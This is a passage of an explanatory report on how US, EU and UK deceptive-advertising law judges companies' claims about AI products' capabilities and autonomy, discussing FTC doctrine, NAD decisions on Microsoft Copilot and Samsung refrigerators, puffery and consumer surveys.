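# Over-promising in consumer AI advertising: how deceptive-advertising law judges capability and autonomy claims, and what happens to trust

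## Deceptive-advertising law and the AI claims it is applied to

Deceptive-advertising law prohibits misleading buyers about a product. In the United States it rests mainly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, enforces Section 5 and applies the same test to claims about artificial intelligence as to claims about diet products or television antennas.

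Companies make very different kinds of claims about their AI products. According to a 2025 FTC complaint, Workado advertised a tool for detecting machine-written text as 98 percent accurate. Apple told phone buyers that a set of AI features was "available now". Microsoft promised that its Copilot assistant works "seamlessly" across a customer's data, and Tesla used the name Autopilot for software that steers a car while the driver supervises. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a "robot lawyer", a claim that led to an FTC order in January 2025, according to Covington's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (Inside Privacy, 2026). BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes another FTC case, which concerned the claim that a conversational AI could replace human customer-service staff.

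All of these are capability claims, meaning express or implied statements about what a product can do or how well it does it. The claim about customer-service staff is also an autonomy claim, since it tells buyers that the product does the job without human supervision or work. Anyone with sample texts can test the 98 percent figure, but testing "seamlessly" requires first deciding what it means. A product name makes no statement itself, though buyers may infer one from it. The law still applies the same test to all of these claims.

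### The three elements of deception

That test comes from the *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter of 14 October 1983 from the FTC to the chairman of a congressional committee (FTC, 1983). The statement sets out the common elements of the agency's earlier decisions. A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect a buyer's choice or conduct.

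An advertising claim may be express, in which case its words fix its meaning, or implied. An implied claim is one that reasonable buyers take from an advertisement that never states it. The FTC may find an implied claim by reading the whole advertisement, or it may need outside evidence, such as a survey. A seller can also mislead by omitting a fact, if what the seller does say creates a false belief without it. The FTC also treats the sale itself as an implied claim that the product is fit for the purposes for which the company sells it. Those purposes are plain for a dishwasher, but for a general-purpose AI assistant, which is meant for an open-ended range of tasks, they depend largely on what the advertising has led people to expect.

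The reasonable consumer is the ordinary member of the advertisement's audience. A seller is not liable for every misreading. In an old example the FTC repeated, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but a baker in Ohio may still sell it under that name. If an advertisement conveys two meanings to reasonable people and one is false, however, the seller is liable for the false one. When an advertisement targets a particular group, such as children or doctors, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. The same benchmark score could therefore mislead phone buyers but not software engineers.

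The FTC rarely has much difficulty showing materiality, because it presumes that express claims are material, as is information about a product's central characteristics, such as its purpose, safety, efficacy and cost. Most capability claims fall into one of these categories. Where no presumption applies, the agency can look to other evidence, such as whether a product with the advertised feature costs more than a comparable one without it.

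Intent is not an element of deception, so a company that sincerely believes its accuracy figure can still deceive. Proof of intent does make the FTC's case easier, because the agency presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, and infers that an intended implied claim was material. The FTC also "need not prove actual injury", as Fair (2019) notes in an outline of FTC law. It treats materiality and injury as the same concept, since buyers who would have chosen differently have already lost something. Free Press (2026), a media-advocacy group, adds that the FTC need not show that any particular consumer believed the falsehood.

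Two FTC commissioners dissented from the test in 1983. In earlier decisions, the FTC had often considered only whether an advertisement had a "tendency or capacity" to deceive, and critics thought the words "likely" and "reasonably" weakened that standard. But the test has lasted. The FTC attached it to its *Cliffdale Associates* decision the next year, and a federal appeals court cited it with approval in *Kraft v. FTC* in 1992, as Fair records.

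Advertisers also have a separate duty to hold evidence for an objective claim before they make it. Lawyers call this evidence substantiation or a reasonable basis, and the FTC has issued a Statement on Advertising Substantiation about the duty. A claim made without such evidence is deceptive even if it later proves true. How much evidence an advertiser needs depends on factors from the FTC's 1972 *Pfizer* decision.

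### Who enforces the rules

The FTC can bring a case before its own administrative judge or, under Section 13(b) of the Act, ask a federal court for an injunction. Most companies settle, usually through a consent order, which binds the company's later conduct and typically includes no admission. A company that breaks the order faces civil penalties, but the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive advertisement. Since the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* in 2021, the FTC also cannot use Section 13(b) to recover buyers' money and must use another legal route.

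Every state has its own statute against deceptive practices, which the state attorney general enforces alone or with the FTC. In October 2026, the attorneys general of Utah and Nevada joined the FTC in a suit over contact-lens prices (*Wiley Consumer Protection Download*, 2026). They could also join the FTC in a suit over an AI claim. A licensing agency can act too, as California's Department of Motor Vehicles did over Tesla's product names.

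Buyers cannot sue under the FTC Act, so they rely on state statutes, often in class actions. Unlike the FTC, a private plaintiff usually has to show a loss, for example that she paid more for a phone because of the promised features. A class of buyers can therefore recover nothing over an advertisement that the FTC could successfully challenge as deceptive.

Competitors can sue over false advertising under Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. A rival must show that the claim reduced its sales or damaged its reputation. Courts generally presume that a literally false claim deceives, but a rival who challenges an implied message normally needs a survey of what people understood the ad to mean.

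Competitors have a quicker and cheaper route through the National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body. NAD reviews national advertising and recommends changes. Compliance is voluntary, but NAD can refer a company that refuses to the FTC. Fleischaker (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight, reports in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* that regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers use NAD's decisions, although they lack the force of law. Fleischaker also reports that NAD repeatedly finds companies presenting unreleased AI features as available, staging demonstrations that imply a performance the product cannot consistently deliver, and basing productivity claims on users' impressions instead of measurements. The Securities and Exchange Commission pursues the same exaggerations, often under the label "AI washing", when they mislead investors.

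### European and British rules

European Union law reaches a similar result through the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. To be misleading under the directive, a practice must contain false information or be likely to deceive the average consumer, even if every statement in it is correct. It must also be likely to cause a transactional decision that the consumer would not otherwise have made. The directive covers statements about a product's availability, fitness for purpose and expected results, so it fits AI advertising well. The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect", a standard similar to the American reasonable consumer. National authorities can stop a misleading practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence.

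The rules on evidence differ more. Once a dispute has begun, Article 12 of the directive lets a court or authority require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate. An American advertiser that publishes an accuracy figure in March and first tests the product in June has already broken the law, whatever the test shows. Under the wording of Article 12, a European trader could defend the same figure with the June results if they supported it.

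On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, which would apply directly in all 27 member states. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would carry over the rules on misleading actions and omissions and add new rules on manipulative design, influencer marketing and other digital practices. According to a recital cited in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission chose a regulation because it wants to enforce some of these rules itself and can do so only where they apply directly. The Commission could fine a company up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements. The regulation would apply 12 months after it enters into force, but Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so the directive still applies.

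For capability claims, the enforcement powers probably matter more than the new prohibitions, because misleading claims are already prohibited. One clarification could still be useful. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a transactional decision. A promise of future features that keeps a subscriber from cancelling would then clearly fall within the rules, even though the subscriber buys nothing new. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, notes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal also has provisions on AI agents that act on people's behalf, but objects that the package leaves too much of the responsibility with users.

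Britain kept the substance of the directive after leaving the EU and moved it into the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide without going to court that a company has misled consumers, and fine it up to 10 percent of worldwide turnover. A company that would receive only an order in a first FTC case could therefore be fined heavily in Britain for the same advertisement. British practice on evidence is closer to the American rule, because the Advertising Standards Authority, the industry's self-regulator, applies a code that requires marketers to hold documentary proof of objective claims before publishing them.

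### Why the law ties advertising to trust

Economists have a fairly exact account of why false claims harm people beyond the buyers who believe them, and it starts with what buyers can check. Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), separated search qualities, which a buyer can inspect before paying, from experience qualities, which a buyer learns only by using the product. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added credence qualities, which ordinary use does not reveal either. Their example was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased.

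AI products have qualities of all these kinds. A shopper can check in the store whether a phone feature is available, and can tell after some weeks of use whether an assistant works smoothly with their own files. The accuracy of the assistant's answers is often a credence quality, because people often ask about things they do not know well enough to spot an error.

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof showed how a market can collapse when buyers cannot observe quality. Suppose used cars range evenly in quality, x, from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every sale could benefit both sides. But buyers see only the price, p. At any price up to 2, only owners who value their cars at p or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A buyer values a car of that quality at 1.5 × p/2, or 0.75p, which is less than the price. At a price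 above 2, all the cars are for sale, but their average quality is 1, so buyers value them at only 1.5. Buyers are therefore unwilling to buy at any price.

Advertising could fix this market by telling buyers what x is, but only if they have reason to believe it. When the seller of a poor product can make the same claim as the seller of a good one at no cost, buyers learn nothing from it. The honest seller then cannot charge more for the better product and has little reason to build it. A penalty for false claims makes lying more expensive than telling the truth, so a company that can make the claim truthfully gains something by making it. Fleischaker reports that FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson made a version of this argument to the Senate in April 2026, when he presented the agency's AI cases as action against companies that "undermine innovation through deception".

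The collapse in Akerlof's example depends on the strong assumption that buyers never return to the same seller, read a review or get a guarantee. Akerlof named guarantees and brand names among the institutions that counteract the problem. The FTC said in 1983 that it looks closely before bringing a case over a cheap, frequently bought product that consumers can easily evaluate, because a seller who depends on repeat purchases has little to gain from lying. An AI assistant with a modest monthly fee doesn't meet all of these conditions, because users can't easily evaluate it, even though it is cheap and they renew often. The lemons model shows how exaggerated AI advertising could lower buyers' trust in one product or in the whole class, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

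### Variation between runs, and change after sale

Deceptive-advertising law developed around products such as encyclopedias, mouthwash and building plots, all of which appear among the FTC's examples in 1983. Two properties of AI products make that law harder to apply.

An AI assistant can answer a request correctly once and get the same request wrong the next time. Most assistants use a language model, which produces text piece by piece. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one partly at random. A successful demonstration shows only one of many possible outputs, so an advertiser can film a real success that most users will seldom see. A free trial can also miss failures. If an assistant fails on one request in twenty, and the failures are independent, a person who tries ten requests has about a 60 percent chance (0.95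 to the tenth power) of seeing no failure.

A buyer of such a product needs to know how often it can do a task, because "it can do this" is neither simply true nor simply false. DiResta (2026) reports in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* that the FTC, in a draft policy of July 2026, accepted that wrong outputs do not by themselves break the law, but held that a company may deceive buyers if it misrepresents how likely those outputs are. Putting a number on that likelihood is harder, because the failure rate depends on the task mix, which is the share of each kind of task in a given user's requests.

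The maker also alters the product remotely after the sale. Test results from spring may describe a model that has been replaced by autumn. A missing feature may arrive six months after purchase, and one that worked may get worse or disappear. Unlike with a toaster, the advertisement, the evidence and the product the buyer owns may therefore concern different versions, so whoever judges the claim has to decide which version it was about. European law is somewhat better suited to this because the directive covers practices before, during and after a transaction.

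### FTC action from 2024 to late 2026

The FTC announced Operation AI Comply on 25 September 2024, with five cases. One was against DoNotPay, and another was against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate consumer reviews in bulk. The other three concerned schemes that promised income from AI-run online shops. One of these was FBA Machine, whose customers lost more than $15 million, according to the FTC.

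The administration that took office in January 2025 issued an AI Action Plan that July, directing the FTC to review existing orders and seek to undo any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the agency set aside the Rytr order. According to DiResta, it reasoned that the complaint had not alleged that Rytr itself wrote deceptive material, that the tool was inherently deceptive, or that the company had reason to know that users would break the law with it. Cases over companies' claims about their own products continued. Fleischaker counts more than a dozen in 2025 and notes that many involved claims made to other businesses, and that the FTC also charged suppliers who gave resellers deceptive sales material. Charging those suppliers is consistent with the Rytr decision, because the material they provided was itself deceptive, while Rytr provided only a tool that users might misuse.

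Most of the cases that DiResta reviews have simple facts. Workado promoted its detector for general use, but the FTC alleged that it had trained the underlying model mainly to classify academic writing. Air AI, which sold the conversational AI mentioned above, accepted a proposed order with an $18 million judgment over earnings promises, refund guarantees and performance claims. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold advertisers a service called "Active Listening", which supposedly chose its audience from conversations that smart devices had overheard. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data and consisted of email lists bought from data brokers and resold at a markup. The FTC (2026) made its orders against the three firms final on 27 August, for a total of $930,000.

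None of these cases required the FTC to decide how reliable a general-purpose assistant must be before its maker may call it reliable. NAD, state agencies and private plaintiffs, rather than the FTC, have taken up claims by the large consumer brands. For now, applying the doctrine to general-purpose assistants means extrapolating from cases about products that did one job badly or did not exist.

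The draft policy of July 2026 comes closest to addressing such assistants directly. The FTC (2026) asked for comments on it until 31 July, after a 2–0 vote, and does not appear to have adopted a final version since. It mainly addresses companies that secretly steer a model's answers toward ideological ends, and state laws that might push them to do so. But its argument starts from a general premise about advertising. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC cites AI companies' own marketing as evidence that they have promised the best and most reliable answer their technology allows. If reasonable consumers have taken that promise from years of advertising, it is an implied claim that makers of assistants will also have to meet in ordinary, non-political cases.

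The draft has met strong opposition. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Even a final version would create no new legal obligation. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit say the president can now remove commissioners at will, so enforcement may follow the White House's priorities more closely. That makes the agency's choice of targets less predictable than its test for deception, which has been in place since 1983.

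A regulator, judge, advertiser or critic who applies that test to an AI claim takes these steps:

1. Find the message: work out the net impression, which is what the advertisement as a whole told a reasonable consumer, including any suggestion that the product acts on its own.
2. Check the evidence that the advertiser held for that message, and whether it matches the tasks buyers have in mind and the version they receive.
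3. Judge any qualifying disclosure, a statement in the advertisement that limits the claim before the buyer decides.
4. Choose a remedy, from a change of wording to a refund or a corrective disclosure, which tries to undo the false belief.

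## Working out what an advertisement tells a reasonable buyer

An advertisement for an AI assistant usually combines a slogan, some sentences about features, a video and perhaps a chart of test scores. Before anyone can check the evidence, they have to decide what claims the advertisement makes as a whole. They identify the audience, list the express and implied claims, set aside puffery (vague or obviously exaggerated praise that buyers do not take as a statement of fact), and ask which of the remaining claims are material.

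### From the words to the net impression

The audience comes first because people with different knowledge take different messages from the same words. A software developer who reads that a model has a "one-million-token context window" understands that it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, but someone who wants help with a tax form probably doesn't. Companies advertise most assistants on public web pages that both people read, so they can rarely assume that readers have the expert knowledge to fill in what the page leaves out.

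Listing the express claims mostly means copying out sentences, numbers and labels. Identifying the implied claims takes more judgment. The FTC considers the whole document, which phrases appear next to each other, and the nature of the claim and the transaction. Quoting an earlier case, it examines "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". An FTC statement in the Federal Register (2016) applies the same approach to an advertisement's format. Suppose a page shows a chart of bar-exam scores directly above the words "Ask about your lease". Many people would take the two together to mean that the assistant reads leases as well as a lawyer, though neither states this.

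The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so an advertiser gains little by showing that most buyers understood the claim correctly.

### Measuring the message with a survey

A consumer-perception survey counts how many likely buyers take a particular message from an advertisement, so the answer doesn't depend on a lawyer's guess. Researchers recruit likely buyers and randomly assign them to two groups. One group sees the real advertisement, and the other sees a control, which is the same advertisement with the challenged words removed or changed. Both groups then answer the same questions, often starting with an open-ended one about what the advertisement communicates.

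Suppose the challenged words are "works seamlessly across all your data", and the control version reads "works with your data". The researchers count the people who say the assistant moves material between programs without manual copying. If 45 percent take this message from the real advertisement and 15 percent from the control, the researchers attribute the 30-point difference to the wording.

The 15 percent matter because some people guess, some agree with whatever a question suggests, and some already believed this about AI. *Control Foundations*, a guide to survey controls, explains that a suitable control group rules out nearly all such competing explanations. In false-advertising cases, a "significant" result generally means about 20 percent of consumers after subtracting the control, according to Analysis Group's *Surveying the Truth* (2016). The 30 points in the example would pass,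 but sample size also matters. With 200 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 21 to 39 points. With 50 in each, it widens to about 13 to 47, so the true effect could easily be below 20.

The choice of control can decide the result. If the control had read "works easily across your data", perhaps 35 percent would have taken the same message from it, and the net figure would have dropped to 10 points. If years of AI marketing have already taught consumers to expect the best possible answer, as the FTC's draft policy assumed, people in the control group expect it too, and the survey subtracts their belief as noise. The survey can therefore measure only what the one advertisement adds to those expectations.

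Surveys can also help with materiality, which Brattle's *The Use of Surveys in Lanham Act Cases* (2023) calls the "so what question". In an example from the National Law Review, 47 percent of people prefer a brand when its description includes the false claim, and 20 percent prefer it without the claim. The claim accounts for the 27-point difference, which is more than half of the brand's appeal.

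Many cases have no survey. The FTC then relies on its own reading of the advertisement, and NAD's staff put themselves in the consumer's place. In *Pernod Ricard v. Bacardi*, a federal appeals court held that judges need not consider even an existing survey when the label as a whole leaves no room for a reasonable consumer to be misled, as Kelley Drye's *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment With Consumer Survey Evidence* (2011) reports.

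The lack of buyer surveys is a weakness in the AI cases. Katten's *NAD Signals Increased Scrutiny of AI Advertising Claims* notes that NAD opened all of the 2025 AI cases itself, so no competitor had a reason to pay for a survey. The decisions rely on how a few experienced lawyers read the advertisements. Those readings are probably good guesses, but nobody has checked them against a sample of buyers.

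### The Microsoft 365 Copilot decision

The most detailed of these readings is the National Advertising Division's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Copilot is an AI assistant that Microsoft sells to companies as an add-on to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. It includes Business Chat, a chatbot that draws on a company's files and the web. NAD examined the claims on Microsoft's website and closed the case on 30 May 2025.

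Microsoft argued that its audience was IT and business decision-makers, who typically spend about nine months in a sales process and can ask an account manager questions. NAD replied that the website was open to everyone and also addressed business buyers without technical training. It added that a sales process cannot correct a misleading claim that drew the buyer into it. The FTC likewise said in 1983 that a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth.

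Microsoft's express claims included that Copilot "can synthesize and summarize large amounts of data" and that users can draft new content by pointing to their source material. It demonstrated Copilot summarizing and comparing large documents, drafting emails and agendas, and outlining a presentation, and NAD found the claims supported. The decision contains no error rates, so NAD seems to have read "can summarize" as meaning that the function exists and works, which a demonstration can prove. A buyer might also take it to mean that the summaries are usually right, which a handful of demonstrations would not prove.

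**Limits on files.** The same sentences mentioned no limits, and NAD decided they implied that Copilot would work with all of a user's files, whatever their type, size, length or number. Copilot could actually summarize documents of up to about 80,000 words and rewrite documents of up to about 3,000. Microsoft argued that "large amounts" does not mean unlimited, and that its support pages gave the limits. NAD did not count those pages as disclosures because Microsoft had not linked them to the claims.

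Microsoft still won this point on materiality, because NAD concluded that the file limits did not affect how people used the product. Microsoft's records showed that very few customers had complained about the limits or asked for higher ones. Diagnostic data from a typical work week showed that very few requests failed or returned a shortened result because a file was too large.

This data is better evidence than a lawyer's intuition about whether 3,000 words is enough, but it has gaps. Materiality concerns what buyers would have chosen, but the data covers only people who had already bought. Users who learn about a limit stop testing it, so they drop out of the failure counts. An average can also hide large differences in the tasks users do. Suppose 1 percent of all requests exceed a limit. If these requests are spread evenly across users, each user meets the limit once in a hundred requests.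 If they all come from the 2 percent of users who edit long contracts, and those users each make as many requests as everyone else, half of their requests fail. An advertisement aimed at law firms would then need to state the limit, even if one aimed at offices in general would not.

Microsoft also advertised Copilot as "working seamlessly across all your data" and said that Business Chat helped people "in the flow of work". NAD looked up "seamlessly" and "flow" in a dictionary and decided that buyers could reasonably take the claims to mean that work continues across programs without interruption and with fewer manual steps. Copilot in Word could create a document and Copilot in PowerPoint could create slides, but Business Chat could produce only text, which the user had to copy and paste into the other program. Because Microsoft called all these tools Copilot, NAD thought buyers would not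 necessarily know the difference. It recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose the material limits on how Business Chat helps users.

Microsoft's customer feedback, though limited, again showed no confusion, but this time it did not help the company's case. The decision does not explain the different treatment. A possible reason is that few people ever reached the file limits, whereas anyone who wanted a finished document from Business Chat had to copy and paste. That extra work also contradicted the promise that the product worked "seamlessly".

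The remaining claim was that 67 percent of users "say they are more productive" at 6 weeks, 70 percent at 10 weeks and 75 percent after that. It came from a Microsoft study in which 885 people who used Copilot at work rated their agreement with statements about benefits and time savings on a five-point scale. The percentages matched the results, so the claim was literally true. NAD still found that the study did not support it, because the precise percentages and time frames conveyed an objective gain in productivity, even with the word "say", and the study had measured only what people felt. NAD also thought that people who know Copilot is meant to make them productive may be biased toward reporting that it does.

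NAD arguably faulted Microsoft for reporting a survey accurately, since readers understand the word "say". A survey of readers with a control advertisement could have settled the matter by counting how many thought Microsoft had measured output. Without one, NAD's reading is plausible mainly because the claim appeared in an article about AI adoption and time savings, and businesses buy Copilot for the work it gets done. Separately, if people who found Copilot useless stopped using it early, the share of remaining users reporting a benefit could have risen from 67 to 75 percent after ten weeks even if nobody's productivity had improved.

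NAD recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. NAD did not rule on five other claims, including "Completing everyday tasks 29% faster" and a projected return on investment of 112 to 457 percent, because Microsoft withdrew them during the inquiry. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow the recommendations.

### The Samsung refrigerator and the rule on unqualified words

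A month later NAD published a decision about Samsung refrigerators with AI Vision Inside, a camera system that keeps a list of the food. According to Mon's *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*, the advertising promised that the feature "automatically recognizes" the refrigerator's contents, so that the owner will "always know" what is inside. The system recognized 37 food items, only in the main compartment, and only if they were unpackaged or in clear containers. According to Samsung's *What features does the Bespoke AI Refrigerator have?* (2025), a support page about version 2.0 of the feature, the 37 items are all types of fruit and vegetables, but this version also recognizes some packaged foods and lets owners register up to 50 more kinds.

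According to Mon, a lawyer who advises advertisers, words like "always" and "automatically" convey that there are no material limitations. NAD did not rule on this, because Samsung agreed to change its claims during the inquiry and NAD did not review them on their merits (BBB National Programs, *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Samsung Bespoke Refrigerator Claims Supported*, 2025). The Copilot decision is stronger authority, because NAD found that sentences containing neither word conveyed that there were no material limitations.

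The two cases suggest a general rule that if an advertisement says what a product does without qualification, reasonable buyers will understand that the product does it without material limits. To apply the rule, an advertiser can list the real limits on inputs, settings and conditions, and ask whether ordinary buyers would run into them during the advertised use. Few Copilot users had files that were too long, but almost every household has food outside a list of 37 items or leftovers in an opaque tub.

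NAD has applied the same reasoning to products with no AI in them. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard* (2026) describes two such decisions from May 2026. In the first, SharkNinja had advertised an air purifier with the words "Clean Air 100%", which NAD thought could mean that the air was free of all pollutants, when the figure meant that particles had fallen to the lowest level the sensor could detect. In the second, a maker of storage bags had tests showing that its bags keep moisture stable when people follow the instructions, but NAD found no support for the unqualified word "ensure". Courts may be starting to take the same approach. Mealey's *Judge Largely Denies Motion To Dismiss Beats Headphones False Advertising Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California let most of a suit over Beats headphones continue. Apple's subsidiary had advertised the headphones as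 fully compatible with Android, although some features do not work there. The judge has not yet decided whether the advertising was deceptive.

A small change of wording can solve the problem. Samsung's product page, *Bespoke 4-Door Flex Refrigerator*, states that the camera "recognizes select fresh foods". Buyers can infer from "select" that the list of foods is limited, though not how short it is. Improving the product can also make the broad wording true. CES's award listing, *Family Hub with AI Vision Inside Powered by AI Agent*, describes a newer Samsung refrigerator that uses a large language model and can "identify unlimited items", including packaged and processed foods. If it recognizes nearly everything people keep in a refrigerator, the old 37-item limit no longer matters. But "unlimited" is now an express claim, and a camera still cannot see into an opaque tub.

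### "Smartest", "PhD-level" and the limits of puffery

The rule on unqualified words applies only to statements that buyers take as fact. The FTC generally does not pursue exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, and European law similarly allows exaggerated statements that advertisers do not mean literally. Advertisers of AI assistants will probably rely on this exception for slogans such as "the smartest assistant" or "PhD-level intelligence".

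Advertisers can reasonably argue that a court cannot test the claim that an assistant is as smart as someone with a doctorate, because nobody can say what observation would prove it false. There is no agreed scale of smartness for assistants. People with doctorates also differ enormously in ability, and a doctorate in chemistry doesn't qualify someone to advise on a divorce. Buyers have also heard a great deal of technology advertising and presumably discount some of it.

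Judges have accepted versions of this argument for other products, in rulings that the law professor Rebecca Tushnet covers on her blog. *Mix-and-match ad campaign actionable but "instant whitening" claims were mere puffery* (Tushnet, 2026) describes a court's finding that "instant", said of a tooth whitener, was a general and subjective claim that nobody could quantify. *"Higher standard of safety" is puffery even as to child car seats* (Tushnet, 2026) describes another court's dismissal of claims over a child car seat that its maker had advertised with "advanced technologies" and "the highest standard of safety". That court also noted that judges had disagreed about Uber's similar promises, such as "the safest rides on the road". If safety claims about car seats can be puffery, "smartest" by itself probably can be too.

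There are far fewer decisions about AI. Lawyers for iPhone buyers who sued Apple over its AI features told the court in May 2026 that there were "virtually no appellate court opinions" on AI products, as Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) reports. The rulings that do exist point in both directions:

- A federal court in California dismissed a case about a company's statements on its AI capabilities because they were puffery or concerned the future, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025).
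- A Delaware court refused to excuse false statements that a working AI product existed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026). The statements had been used to attract investment, so the case concerned fraud on an investor and not consumer advertising.

The two results are compatible because a claim that a product works at all is either true or false, while a general boast about AI capability may be neither.

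The main reply to the vagueness argument is that context can give a vague word a definite meaning. In the 1970s an advertiser called a television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that this was puffery. The FTC disagreed, because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made people more likely to believe the antenna was better than others. A federal appeals court reasoned similarly in 2000 about the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", a teaching example in Beebe's *Trademark Law* (2014). The court held that the slogan alone was puffery, but became a misleading statement of fact once the company ran it alongside specific comparisons of sauce and dough. Papa John's still won, because its rival, Pizza Hut, had not proved that the claim affected what people bought.

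NAD is quicker than the courts to treat advertising language as a factual claim. Noom, a weight-loss company, sold a low-dose drug program with the words "A Smarter Start" and defended them as puffery. Simpson Thacher reports that NAD decided the phrase, next to "A Smaller Dose", implied a measurable health benefit and needed support. In the refrigerator case, NAD treated "the industry's smartest fridge" as a claim to be better than competitors in both connected and AI features. It found the claim supported because Samsung's SmartThings app and hub were unique. That finding is rather generous, since a unique feature doesn't show that a refrigerator is better at recognizing food.

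Calling an AI assistant the "smartest" becomes a factual claim when the advertiser places the word beside a ranking or a named rival. "PhD-level" is closer to a factual claim even without such context, because it refers to a real qualification. If the page also shows a score on a test of graduate-level science questions, buyers can reasonably conclude that the company compared the model with people who have doctorates. The advertiser then needs results from that comparison for the model buyers will use.

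Even a genuine score may support less than the slogan implies. A high score in science shows that a model can answer certain questions at a doctoral level, but someone who uses the assistant to interpret a blood test may take "PhD-level" to mean that they can trust its answers there as they would an expert's. A model can do original mathematics and still misread a phone bill, so the score may measure quite different abilities from those the slogan suggests. A slogan that names a profession is even more specific, because buyers know roughly what an accountant, for example, does. DoNotPay's "robot lawyer" is the clearest example, and it is plainly specific enough to test.

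### Claims as broad as "helps with anything"

No regulator or court appears to have decided whether "helps with anything" is deceptive in an advertisement for a general-purpose assistant. Under existing doctrine, the literal meaning would probably not matter much, because hardly anyone believes that a chatbot can unblock a drain. An advertiser is no more liable for that reading than for the belief that Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

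Reasonable buyers would still take a more modest message from the slogan, that the assistant gives useful help with the things people ordinarily ask assistants to do. That is a factual claim, and it matches the FTC's principle that selling a product implies it is fit for its purpose. The company is responsible for that claim even though "anything" is an exaggeration. If the assistant refuses all medical questions, cannot open common file types or is usually wrong about local opening hours, many buyers will run into the problem, and the slogan needs a qualification. A failure in a rare programming language would be more like Copilot's 80,000-word limit.

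The rest of the advertisement would often decide the case. If a video shows the assistant planning a trip, checking a contract and explaining a rash, the company has chosen those tasks as examples of "anything" and should be able to support each one. The verb also matters, because "does your taxes" is an autonomy claim and promises much more than "helps with your taxes", which leaves the user in charge.

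The outcome would also depend on who decides. A judge who sees only the slogan in a buyer's complaint would probably dismiss the claim as puffery. NAD would read the whole page and probably ask for evidence on the tasks shown there. The FTC could read it the same way, but its AI cases so far suggest it would look for a more specific false statement before pursuing a case. A company that wants to know in advance could run the survey described above, with "helps with many writing and research tasks" as the control, and ask people which tasks they would now hand to the assistant without checking the result.

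## Judging a claim that a product acts on its own

An autonomy claim such as "does your taxes" leads buyers to expect that they can stop paying attention. An advertiser can give that impression without writing a plainly false sentence, since nearly every automated product does some part of its job alone. No FTC rule defines when a product acts on its own, so a regulator or critic has to apply the general test for deception. Four questions make the claim definite enough to judge:

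1. Which task does the product do, and where does that task begin and end?
2. Under which conditions does it do the task?
3. What does a person still have to do, whether watching the product, approving its steps or finishing its work?
4. Who bears the cost when the product makes a mistake?

The reviewer answers each question twice, once as a reasonable consumer would after seeing the advertisement and once from the facts. If the answers differ in a way that would affect the consumer's choice, the claim is deceptive.

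The first question matters because everyday verbs are vague about where a job ends. An assistant that "handles refunds" might draft a reply to the customer, or it might decide who gets a refund and issue it. Engineers have largely settled the second and third questions for cars with the driving automation scale from the standards body SAE. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no driver within its conditions, and a Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a person could drive. Office software has no comparable scale in common use, so an advertiser who calls it "autonomous" could mean almost any of these arrangements.

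Supervising a product can use up much of the time it was supposed to save. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand. An assistant does it unaided, but the user needs 10 minutes to check each result and has to redo one in five by hand. The user spends 16 minutes per task on average (10 + 0.2 × 30) and saves 14. The product is useful, but someone who saw an advertisement saying "it does the job for you" would expect to save nearly all of the 30 minutes.

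Answering the fourth question usually means reading the contract. If the terms of service make users responsible for checking everything the assistant does, they cannot safely leave it alone as the advertisement invites them to. Courts may also divide the cost differently from the contract. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third at fault for a fatal crash with Autopilot engaged, and the driver at fault for the rest. The verdict against Tesla came to $243 million, and a federal judge upheld it in February 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*.

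### California's case against Tesla

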